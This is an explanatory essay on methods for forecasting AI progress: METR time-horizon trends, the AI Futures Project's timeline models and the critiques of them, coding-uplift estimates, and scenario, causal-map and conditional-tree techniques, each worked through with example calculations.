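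Surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models based on computation don't seem to be very independent sources of evidence about AI. AI researchers read the same papers, use the same AI models and hear the same predictions from the heads of the same few companies. Survey respondents and prediction market traders all saw ChatGPT, and many of them had presumably read the forecasts from the computation-based models. Sarma and colleagues note that all three methods have moved towards earlier dates, and argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal, but these shared influences seem to weaken that argument.

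In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the extinction question from the 2023 survey, running each available setting five times. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. A forecaster who treated the models as 241 experts would conclude that the risk was known quite precisely.

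Kauk rejects that reading. The models' training data probably included published surveys, and 18% of their written explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also shape how models respond to such questions. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave somewhat higher answers, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Better models may understand the risk better, but Kauk's data can't establish that. Newer models agreed with each other more closely, which might only mean that their training data overlap more.

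The study doesn't help much with AGI timing, because its questions were about extinction and there were no outcomes to score the answers against. A better test would be to ask language models for dates or quantities that became known only after their training ended, and compare their ranges with the actual values, as Cooke does with seed questions. Until someone has done that for AI progress, a language model's prior is best treated as a summary of what people have already written. Adding it to a panel of people who wrote some of that material would count their opinions twice.

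The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, decided not to rely on expert surveys and built its own model instead. It explains in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that experts are nowhere near a consensus, that most don't seem to have thought much about AGI forecasting, and that their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Data support only some of the model's parameters. The group describes the rest as "intuitive guesses", which are also expert judgements, but from a much smaller group of people.

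## Combining a short trend with judged parameters

The AI Futures Project's model therefore combines measurements with judgement. For example, measurements show how quickly AI systems have been getting better at programming, but the forecasters have to judge how good a system must be before a company could do without its programmers. The measurements come mainly from METR, whose time horizons featured in the argument about Cotra's anchors.

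### What METR measures

A system's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete, depends on the success rate required. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks in software and research. METR timed people on the tasks, gave the same tasks to AI systems, and fitted a logistic curve to each system's results. In simplified form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*],

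where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, and *β* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A task with *t* = *h* has a 50% chance. For an 80% chance, (*t*/*h*)^*β* has to be 1/4, so if *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15.

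METR then plots the horizons against the models' release dates. On a logarithmic scale the points lie roughly on a straight line, so the doubling time is roughly constant. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days since 2023, and 196 days since 2019. The 196-day figure mixes two versions of the test, because METR did not re-estimate GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks.

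METR has very little data on long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in its newer set take people 16 hours or longer, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results, treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. According to the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*, METR also had just 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell.

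The human times are also uncertain. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of a task the contributor wrote and 10 hours for the hard version. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people.

Errors like these matter less if they affect every model equally, because they move the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A 20% error in a horizon is only a third of a doubling, or one to two months of progress. Errors that mostly affect the newest models are worse, because they change the slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation (a technique that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve) that had raised the horizons of recent models more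 than those of early ones. Correcting it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR fitted the three doubling times above before making this correction.

### From 12 hours to a work-year

Suppose a forecaster decides that an AI can do the whole job of a software engineer once its 50% horizon reaches one work-year, or 2,000 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. (The estimate for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, is only "at least 16 hours", so it makes a poor starting point.) The number of doublings still needed is

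log₂(2,000/12) ≈ 7.4.

A threshold of three work-years needs another 1.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Wait for one work-year | Wait for three work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 131 days | 2.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 196 days | 4.0 years | 4.8 years |

With the one-year threshold, the date is late 2027 at the fastest rate and early 2030 at the slowest. Tripling the threshold adds five to ten months. Requiring 80% success would add a similar amount, if the ratio between the two horizons is the same as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

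This calculation illustrates how sensitive the answer is to the inputs, and is not a forecast. It extends the trend to tasks 125 times as long as the 16 hours at which METR's measurements become unreliable. It also assumes that a one-year horizon is enough. METR (2026) warns that the time horizon refers to the human labour a task would take, not the length of time an AI can work independently. The horizon also applies only to the kind of tasks METR tests, and an engineer's job includes a lot that those tasks leave out.

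Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's models, wonders whether automating coding would require an 80% horizon of one month or one of 100 years. Those two thresholds are about ten doublings apart, which would take 2.5 years at the fastest of METR's rates and 5.5 years at the slowest.

### The model behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, along with the models its authors had used to judge whether the dates were plausible. The target was a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the two models works like this:

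1. Start with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.
2. Let it double, with the first doubling taking about 4.5 months.
3. Decide whether later doublings take the same time, less time or more. The authors gave a 45% probability to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth that slows down.
4. Stop at the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the project, chose ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks.
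5. Add some months for making the system cheap and fast, then shorten the whole wait because AI will speed up AI research.

The program repeats this many times, each time drawing new values for most of the inputs from the authors' ranges, so it produces a distribution of dates instead of a single date. This is called a Monte Carlo simulation.

Only the first two steps use measurements, and the second also involves a judgement. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, with signs of a faster pace since 2024, and the authors gave more weight to the faster pace.

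If the first doubling takes *t*₁ and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

*t*₁ × (1 − *d*^*n*) / (1 − *d*).

With *t*₁ = 4.5 months and *d* = 0.9, the waits before the fifth step are as follows.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six work-weeks (250 hours) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
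| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The assumed shape of the curve also determines how much the choice of threshold matters. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. It would be reached 28 months later than Jurkovic's if every doubling takes the same time, but only eight months later if each doubling takes less time than the last.

### titotal's critique

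In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of these models, mainly of the superexponential curve. As *n* grows, the formula above approaches *t*₁/(1 − *d*), which is 45 months here. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within four years, and would do so in the same month even if it had started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a less capable AI should have a slower first doubling. In the nanosecond case, this makes the first doubling take about 16 years and puts the infinite horizon about 163 years away, which is far more sensible.

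Suppose METR's tasks mismeasure the horizon, and its true value in April 2025 was 7.5 minutes. If the first doubling time is fixed, reaching ten work-years takes one more doubling, but this is the last and shortest one, and it adds less than a month. With the authors' correction, the extra doubling comes at the beginning and adds five months. The published model fixed the first doubling time, so the measured horizon had hardly any effect on its superexponential forecasts. They depended mostly on *t*₁ and on *d*, which was a guess.

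The authors give two reasons to expect superexponential growth. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by METR's definition, an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. Second, long tasks depend on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, and these skills carry over from one long task to another better than specialised knowledge does. Doubling the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years should therefore be easier than doubling it from one minute to two.

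Titotal doubted both. An AI's success rate might keep falling as tasks get longer, as it does for people, in which case the horizon would always be finite. Long tasks may also be harder for AI to learn because there are far fewer examples to train on. The authors accept that the first is possible but think it unlikely, partly because they also require the AI to work at human speed, so a longer task gives it more time.

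The argument from infinite horizons seems sound to me, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. Based on his coding experience, Lifland feels that it becomes substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months, which are longer than METR can measure. He also tried to estimate *d* by comparing the difficulty of different jumps, without looking at what his answers implied for the forecast. Comparing hours with weeks gave 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and *d* applied from the start, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months with a value of 0.93, or after 15 months with 0.7. He settled on a median of 0.92 for the next model, partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly.

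METR's data can't settle the matter either. Titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to the same points, and both fit almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months in that year. The authors say they like this part of the critique and agree that many different lines fit the data, and they rely on the conceptual arguments instead.

The fifth step contained a plain mistake. The program interpolated AI's speed-up of research between Lifland's estimates of about 1.1 times at present and 8.5 times when superhuman coders arrive. It did so on a logarithmic scale, so halfway there research was already running at about three times its original speed (√(1.1 × 8.5)). Titotal noticed the mistake by running the model backwards. The model implied that weaker AI assistance had made AI research much slower in 2022 than in 2025, although Jurkovic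 had estimated that the assistance was worth only 3% to 30%. Fixing the mistake moved the median nine months later.

The second model, which the authors preferred, began with the date when AI would reach a high score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. The write-up showed a logistic curve fitted to past scores, but Titotal found that the simulation didn't use the curve's output. It used date ranges that the forecasters had entered themselves, which Lifland said the curve had informed. A reader who saw the curve could easily have thought that this date was estimated from data, when the forecasters had set its range by judgement. The authors accept that they combined the parts of this model badly.

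The project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. Addressing all the problems they raised, and making a few small improvements of its own, moved the simpler model's median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters argue that 2027 is still a serious possibility, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That may be right, but a shift of more than two years is large for a forecast whose original median was little more than two years away.

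### The December 2025 model

The model that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 is much more elaborate. It has three stages.

The first ends with the *automated coder*, an AI that can replace a leading developer's whole coding staff. The authors extend METR's trend to the time horizon they think this requires, and convert the result into an amount of effective compute. Cotra instead used brains and evolution to estimate the compute needed. The date then depends on how fast effective compute grows, which depends on chips, the number of human researchers and how much AI speeds up the work.

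The second stage ends with an AI that matches the best human researcher in *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The third runs from there to superintelligence. Progress in that stage accelerates by itself only if better taste outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, a balance like the one between *λ* and *β* in the growth equation earlier. With Lifland's median inputs, better taste doesn't outweigh that difficulty, and if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. Doublings do get faster in 38% of his simulations. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on this subject than on the date of the automated coder.

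| Input | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Time horizons of recent models | METR's measurements |
| Present doubling time | METR's measurements, plus a judgement about which years to use |
| Growth in computing power and staff | Projections by the authors |
| Speed at which AI's research taste improves | Analogy with how fast AI passed through the human range on other measures |
| Horizon an automated coder needs | Judgement |
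| Change in difficulty from one doubling to the next | Theory and judgement |

The new model gave considerably later dates. For the superhuman coder, which both models can forecast, the April model with median inputs gave January 2027 if growth was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential. The December model gave December 2031, a shift of between three and five years. The authors break down the five-year version roughly as follows:

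- AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding (two years). The old model had assumed that a permanent doubling of research speed would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency, with no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. It had also set the intermediate speed-ups too high, and the interpolation mistake explains about half of that excess.
- Computing power and staff grow more slowly (one year).
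- Researchers need computing power for experiments, which the old model had left out (one year).
- Various parameters changed (one year). About 0.6 of this came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the authors had expected.

By this account, new measurements of time horizons contributed about seven months of the five-year change in the forecast. The authors say that changes to the modelling moved their views more than the new evidence did. Someone who had watched only METR's graph that year would have had little reason to move a forecast by several years in either direction.

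The shape of the curve still matters a great deal. When Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth and kept his other inputs, his forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. With exponential growth and a doubling time of about four months, which is closer to the recent pace, the forecast was 2030. He wasn't sure he should keep the other inputs fixed, because someone who believes in exponential growth probably means something different by a very long time horizon and might choose another threshold.

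### Adjusting the output by hand

With Lifland's inputs, the model's median arrival date for the automated coder was late 2030. He used his judgement to move the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile, the date by which he is 90% sure it will have arrived, from 2062 to 2085. His main reasons were that the model probably contains undiscovered mistakes, and that a shortage of training data could slow progress in ways the model doesn't represent.

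Lifland had done the same with the first model, giving 2030 as his own median for the superhuman coder when the model's output was December 2028, and he is glad he did. The mistakes that critics later found had mostly made that output too early. This is some support for making such adjustments, though it comes from one model and the target has not been reached. The data don't show that the adjustment should be a year and a half instead of six months or four years. Lifland can't use Kahneman and Tversky's formula to choose the size either, because he has no record of similar forecasts to compare with outcomes.

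Adjustments can also make a forecast earlier. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Lifland's median for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was about 1.5 years earlier than the model's. He thinks AI's effects on chip design and the wider economy, which the model leaves out, would speed up the later stages. Kokotajlo kept the model's median for the automated coder but widened the range on both sides. His intuition was that the automated coder could not be more than five years away, but he mostly followed the model.

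The same history shows that the models have had a modest influence on the two men's forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from roughly 2050 to 2030 during 2020, years before METR published a time horizon. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 in January 2024. Since then, the models have moved both medians by a few years at a time. In April 2025 Lifland's median was 2031 and Kokotajlo's was 2028. By January 2026 they were 2035 and the end of 2030.

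### The 2026 updates

Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both forecasts back towards the present. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update switched to METR's new task set, added three recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and revised the estimated present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

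Over ten doublings, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to four saves 15 months. If growth is exponential, lowering the threshold from three years to one saves about six more at the new rate. The shorter doubling time was prompted by measurements, though the authors still had to decide how far to trust the recent pace. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post about the new data, notes that METR's earlier suggestion of a speed-up was based on six data points. Its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) accounts for a large share of developers' computing spending and can no longer grow as fast. Kokotajlo had made a similar argument in December.

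The second change, to the threshold, is harder to assess. The threshold is meant to represent how capable an automated coder must be, and one impressive model is only indirect evidence about that. Its performance may show that models with a given horizon are more useful in practice than Kokotajlo had thought. But if its high score also shortened the estimated doubling time, its success may be counted twice.

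By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had decided that time horizons had serious weaknesses as a basis for the forecast. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the growth should be. The project added two other ways to estimate the requirement for an automated coder. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which is the project's favourite, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

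In its simple form, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The wait is

5 × log₂[(20 − 1)/(2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months,

which gives the spring of 2028. An advantage of this method is that the threshold matters less. The full model's median is an uplift of 32, and using that instead of 20 adds less than four months.

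The present uplift matters much more, and estimates of it vary widely. A METR study estimated it at 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. The wait is 44 months if the uplift starts at 1.04 and 13 months if it starts at 4. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgement about how to weigh these sources.

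Kokotajlo's doubling time has a similar origin. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the comparison is unreliable, because the earlier figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. The authors lengthened the estimate to about 3.5 months because the newer model was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

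All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, since he had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied. The agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the methods share most of the rest of the model and the same few people chose the inputs for each. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster on the project, thought the model's output was too confident when he used his own inputs. He lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

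The August update also clarifies that its forecasts are for when the milestones will arrive if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for governments slowing it down. Some authors had already assumed this and others hadn't thought much about it, so the older medians are a little hard to compare with the new ones.

The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of measurements should narrow the forecast's range on average, but that signs of slower progress could widen it. Later dates spread the probability over more years, and computing power and staff are expected to grow more slowly in those years.

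### Making the weight of the prior explicit

Readers of these models can't easily tell how much of a forecast date comes from METR's data and how much from the authors' judgement. A *hierarchical Bayesian model* could show this. It has several levels, and the quantities at each level vary around a value that the level above supplies. For time horizons, the lowest level would be one AI's attempt at one task, with a chance of success that depends on the AI's ability and the task's difficulty. Difficulties would vary around the values predicted from human completion times, and abilities would vary around a trend over time. The growth rates on METR's tasks and on other benchmarks would vary around a common average.

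In the simplest case, where all the uncertainties follow bell curves, the model's estimate of a growth rate is

estimate = *w* × measured rate + (1 − *w*) × prior rate,

with *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

*τ* and *σ* are the standard deviations (typical errors) of the prior and the measurement. The formula has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction, but the weight follows from two uncertainties that the forecaster has to state.

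METR's 89-day doubling time is equivalent to 4.1 doublings a year. Suppose other benchmarks suggest a prior of 2 doublings a year, and the measurement has a standard deviation of 1 doubling a year (both figures are invented). The last column of the table uses the 7.4 doublings between 12 hours and a work-year.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Weight on METR's data | Estimated doublings per year | Wait for one work-year |
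|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.4 | 3.0 years |
| 1 | 50% | 3.1 | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 80% | 3.7 | 2.0 years |

Two forecasters who disagree about the date could use such a table to find out whether they disagree about the prior or about the quality of METR's data.

The threshold needs a prior too, and METR's results contain almost no information about it. Suppose the forecaster's guess of one work-year has a standard deviation of two doublings, a factor of four either way. In the middle row, uncertainty about growth and the threshold together give the date a standard deviation of about 0.86 years. If METR could measure the growth rate perfectly, that would fall only to about 0.66 years.

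Some people have begun to build the lower levels. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, reanalyses the time horizons with Bayesian methods and finds that the data fit several kinds of growth. In the comments, Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, says he has made a similar model and agrees with the post's way of calculating 80% horizons, which averages over the differences in difficulty between tasks. Another commenter points out that the public data have only one human time per task, which is too little to learn much about those differences, so the results would be "very prior-driven". They suspect this is true of 80% horizons in any case.

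The AI Futures Project's horizon method starts from 80% horizons, so even its measured input may depend on assumptions about how tasks vary. METR has almost no tasks between 16 hours and a work-year long, so the posterior for that part of the path would be nearly the same as the prior.

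## Scenarios and other qualitative models

The AI Futures Project's first model left out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and adding it later moved the forecast by about a year. More careful estimates of the other inputs would not have revealed the omission. Omissions like this happen in the qualitative part of a model, where forecasters decide what to include and which events can occur together, before they choose any numbers.

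### Scenarios built from drivers

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, built a set of AI scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. It used *morphological analysis*, which means listing every combination of the chosen variables and crossing out the ones that don't belong. The work went like this:

1. The researchers began with 25 parameters that could change important decisions about AI (their published tables contain 22).
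2. They kept nine, chosen to be as causally independent of one another as possible. They dropped "upstream" causes, such as a global economic crisis, and "downstream" effects, such as job losses.
3. They turned each one into a yes-or-no statement. "Automated AI R&D", for example, is a yes if AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast, whether or not anyone uses them for it.
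4. Nine yes-or-no statements have 2^9, or 512, combinations. The researchers examined pairs and triples of values and discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy.
5. They grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised these with comments from 20 experts.

The fourth step removes many combinations, because ruling out one pair of values eliminates a quarter of the total. One of the Centre's rules is that the American and Chinese governments won't enter an all-out AI race unless AI can automate AI research. This rule and the three others the Centre describes cut the 512 combinations to 210.

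The rule about the race is a judgement about how governments behave, and someone could reasonably reject it, since governments might start racing because they expect automated research soon. Another rule excludes futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, exist without large-scale misuse. The Centre thought futures with misuse mattered more for policy, though it did not consider the excluded ones unlikely. The number of scenarios that contain an outcome therefore does not indicate how probable that outcome is.

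Two of the published rules have mistakes in them. The open-weight rule is reversed, so it discards open models *without* adequate guardrails, which the Centre wanted to keep. Another rule excludes scenarios that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China when there is no international agreement. The Centre defines a narrow lead as less than a year in its table, but as at least a year in its explanation of the rule. Even with the table's definition, the rule wrongly excludes a Chinese developer that is a year ahead of everyone else. Readers can find these mistakes because the Centre published its rules, whereas they would have no rule to check if a writer had simply never thought of a Chinese front-runner.

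The experts' comments also changed the stories. In the first drafts, an arms race led to acute conflict. Some reviewers thought the rivals might settle into a long standoff, so the Centre wrote both endings.

The largest training run grows 2.5-fold a year at first in the scenarios where progress stalls, and 3.5-fold in those where it takes off. The Centre chose these rates to fit the scenarios after writing them, so the rates make the scenarios easier to compare but are not evidence for any of them.

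### One detailed story

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) tells a single story in detail. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 that followed from it, and continued to 2026. He wanted to avoid arranging events to reach a known ending, which is what most authors do. Sometimes everything he could think of seemed implausible, so he used the best option and moved on.

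The probability of such a story is a product:

P(story) = P(2022) × P(2023 | 2022) × P(2024 | 2022 and 2023) × …

The probability of a scenario is the product of the probabilities of each year's events, given all the earlier ones. This product is tiny for any detailed scenario, and Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge quickly from his scenario.

Choosing the most likely continuation every time can also produce a story with far fewer surprises than real history, even if that story is the best single guess. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, but this happens only 0.6% of the time, and an average sequence has four tails.

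### How the 2021 story turned out

Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table compares some of the story's main claims with what happened.

| Year in the story | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Revenue from the largest models recoups their training costs within about a year | Broadly right |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the controls began in 2022 |
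| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda surges, and the internet splits into ideological territories | Mostly wrong, though the amount of propaganda is hard to measure |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Happened in 2022, against people who didn't know they were playing an AI |
| 2025 | Developers care more about running models for longer than about making them bigger | Broadly right |
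| 2026 | AI assistants become useful, thanks to training on games | The assistants arrived, but developers trained them on maths, coding and web research |

A more systematic attempt, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), picked out 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 completely right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. (The post gives totals of eight and six for the last two groups, but its yearly figures add up to nine and seven.) The share judged completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. Claims about technology generally did better than claims about society. The author spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was about to publish AI 2027 with Kokotajlo.

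Graders can disagree even about claims that contain numbers. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024, and that the largest training run so far would have used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 evaluation lists this among the most impressive predictions. Collier counts it as a miss because developers did train bigger models. The Centre for Future Generations treats Grok 3 as the largest run completed in 2024, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about nine times Kokotajlo's figure.

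The story was still remarkably good for something written more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo says he kept asking what the obvious next use of the technology would be. Models that predict text could become chatbots, chatbots could write notes to themselves while working on an answer, and several such models could work together as agents. He thinks he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. The claims about propaganda depended more on what companies and political parties would choose to do, which he could not work out from the technology.

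In 2021 he challenged anyone who would later criticize him for the misses to produce an equally detailed story from the same year that was more accurate. The challenge is fair, but one successful story is weak evidence about the method, especially since people return to this one partly because it did well. To find out how often such stories succeed, someone would have to collect and grade the forgotten ones too.

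### AI 2027

AI 2027 uses much the same method and ends with superhuman AI agents able to take control from humanity. It draws on trends, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI, according to Manuel's summary *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum. It also uses the quantitative models that titotal criticised. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* has begun to compare the scenario with events.

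The success of the 2021 story is a reason to take AI 2027 more seriously, but it is hard to say how much. Kokotajlo points out that the newer story covers less time but more technological change, including AI that keeps learning while people use it, completely new architectures and an intelligence explosion. His forecasting record only covers changes up to the arrival of agents, so it supports the early chapters of AI 2027 better than the later ones.

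AI 2027 represents only one view of how AI will develop. Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public account of the position that scaling up today's methods will soon produce AGI. A planner would also need scenarios from researchers who expect deep learning to hit limits, and from economists who expect AGI to change the economy slowly.

### Causal maps

A causal map is a diagram with variables as points and arrows running from causes to effects. The Centre for Future Generations describes most of the arrows for such a map in its explanations of the upstream and downstream parameters, though it didn't publish the map itself. For example, a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan would disrupt the supply of chips and so slow the growth of training runs, which would make automated AI research less likely. It would also make an AI race between the US and China more likely.

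These two effects conflict if, as the Centre assumes, there is no race without automated research. To tell which is larger, a forecaster needs a probability for each variable given its direct causes. The following numbers are invented.

| | Taiwan's chips cut off (10%) | Supply continues (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of automated AI research | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of a race if research is automated | 80% | 40% |
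| Overall chance of a race | 16% | 20% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. Weighting its entries by 10% and 90% gives a total probability of just under 20%. With these numbers, losing the chips makes a race slightly less likely. But if the chance of automated research after a disruption were 30% instead of 20%, the chance of a race after a disruption would be 24%, and losing the chips would make a race more likely. The map alone can't settle which is right, but it shows that the answer depends on the chance of automated research after a disruption.

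A map also reduces the number of judgements a forecaster has to make. Describing every combination of nine yes-or-no variables takes 511 probabilities, but 36 are enough if each variable has at most two direct causes. The number falls because the forecaster leaves out arrows, and by leaving one out, the forecaster claims that one variable does not directly affect another. The Centre chose its nine parameters to be as independent as possible, but its rule about the race links two of them.

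### Trees of conditional questions

A conditional tree starts with a question that will have an answer fairly soon and asks for a separate forecast under each answer. Consider the chance that an AI will be able to do a software engineer's whole job by 2035. The forecaster might first ask whether an AI will complete a month-long programming project without help by the end of 2027. Suppose she gives that a 40% chance, and would put the 2035 event at 70% after a yes and 25% after a no. Her overall forecast should be

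0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.43.

If she had earlier said 60%, she has to change at least one of her four numbers. To keep the 60% and both conditional forecasts, she would have to put the chance of a yes on the first question at 78%. Adding questions below each answer produces a larger tree, and the chance of reaching any end point is the product of the probabilities along the path to it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that forecasters often break a target into parts when they are very uncertain. They suggest testing this practice on AI by predicting a language benchmark score from forecasts of two inputs, such as the sizes of the largest model and the largest dataset.

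Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because a government can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether its actions would change that probability. They would ask how the forecast changes under different investment or diplomatic choices.

A conditional probability can differ from the effect of a choice. Suppose governments would agree to restrict AI only after seeing alarming progress. Forecasters might then correctly give AGI a higher chance of arriving by 2035 with a treaty than without one, even though the treaty itself would slow development. A government that read these numbers as cause and effect would wrongly conclude that treaties speed up AI. To prevent this mistake, the question writer has to specify why the treaty happens, or the forecaster has to use a causal map that includes the alarming progress.

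### Errors in multiplying judged steps

Suppose an outcome requires six steps, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance. The probability of all six is 0.8^6, or 26%. At 90% each, it is 53%, about twice as high, but few people can reliably tell an 80% chance from a 90% one when judging an unprecedented event.

The multiplication is only valid if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, which is easy to forget. Imagine that AI progress is either easy, in which case every step has a 95% chance, or hard, in which case every step has a 65% chance, and that the two cases are equally likely. Each step considered separately has an 80% chance. But the chance of all six is

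(0.95^6 + 0.65^6) / 2 ≈ 41%,

well above 26%. Each success makes it more likely that progress is easy, so by the time five steps have succeeded, the sixth has a 91% chance. A forecaster who enters 80% every time has ignored what the earlier successes would teach her.

Listing unnecessary steps can also make a forecast too low. Removing one needless step from the original six raises the result from 26% to 33%. If there is a 20% chance of reaching the outcome another way when the listed route fails, the original 26% becomes 41%. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, for example, useful AI agents came from training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Multiplying the probabilities along that route would have given a very low chance of useful agents by 2026, but the agents arrived by another route.

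Readers tend to find a scenario more probable when it has more detail, because detail makes the outcome easier to imagine. In the early 1980s, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of forecasters for the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group gave a higher probability to both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. This can't be right, since every future that contains both events also contains the break. The invasion makes the account more convincing by supplying a reason for the break, but it also rules out every other way the break could happen.

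Kokotajlo accepts that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims, but he values stories because writing one can change the author's mind. The author may find holes in the plot that they can't fix, or find that an outcome that sounded crazy follows from steps that each make perfect sense. Finding a hole is useful evidence, but finding that each step makes sense is weaker evidence, because six steps that are each 80% likely given the earlier ones have only about a 26% chance of all happening. Writing the story can also raise questions that nobody had asked. Kokotajlo says he only began to think about how chatbots would describe their own feelings, and what companies would train them to say, when he reached that part of the story.

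### Whether scenarios need probabilities

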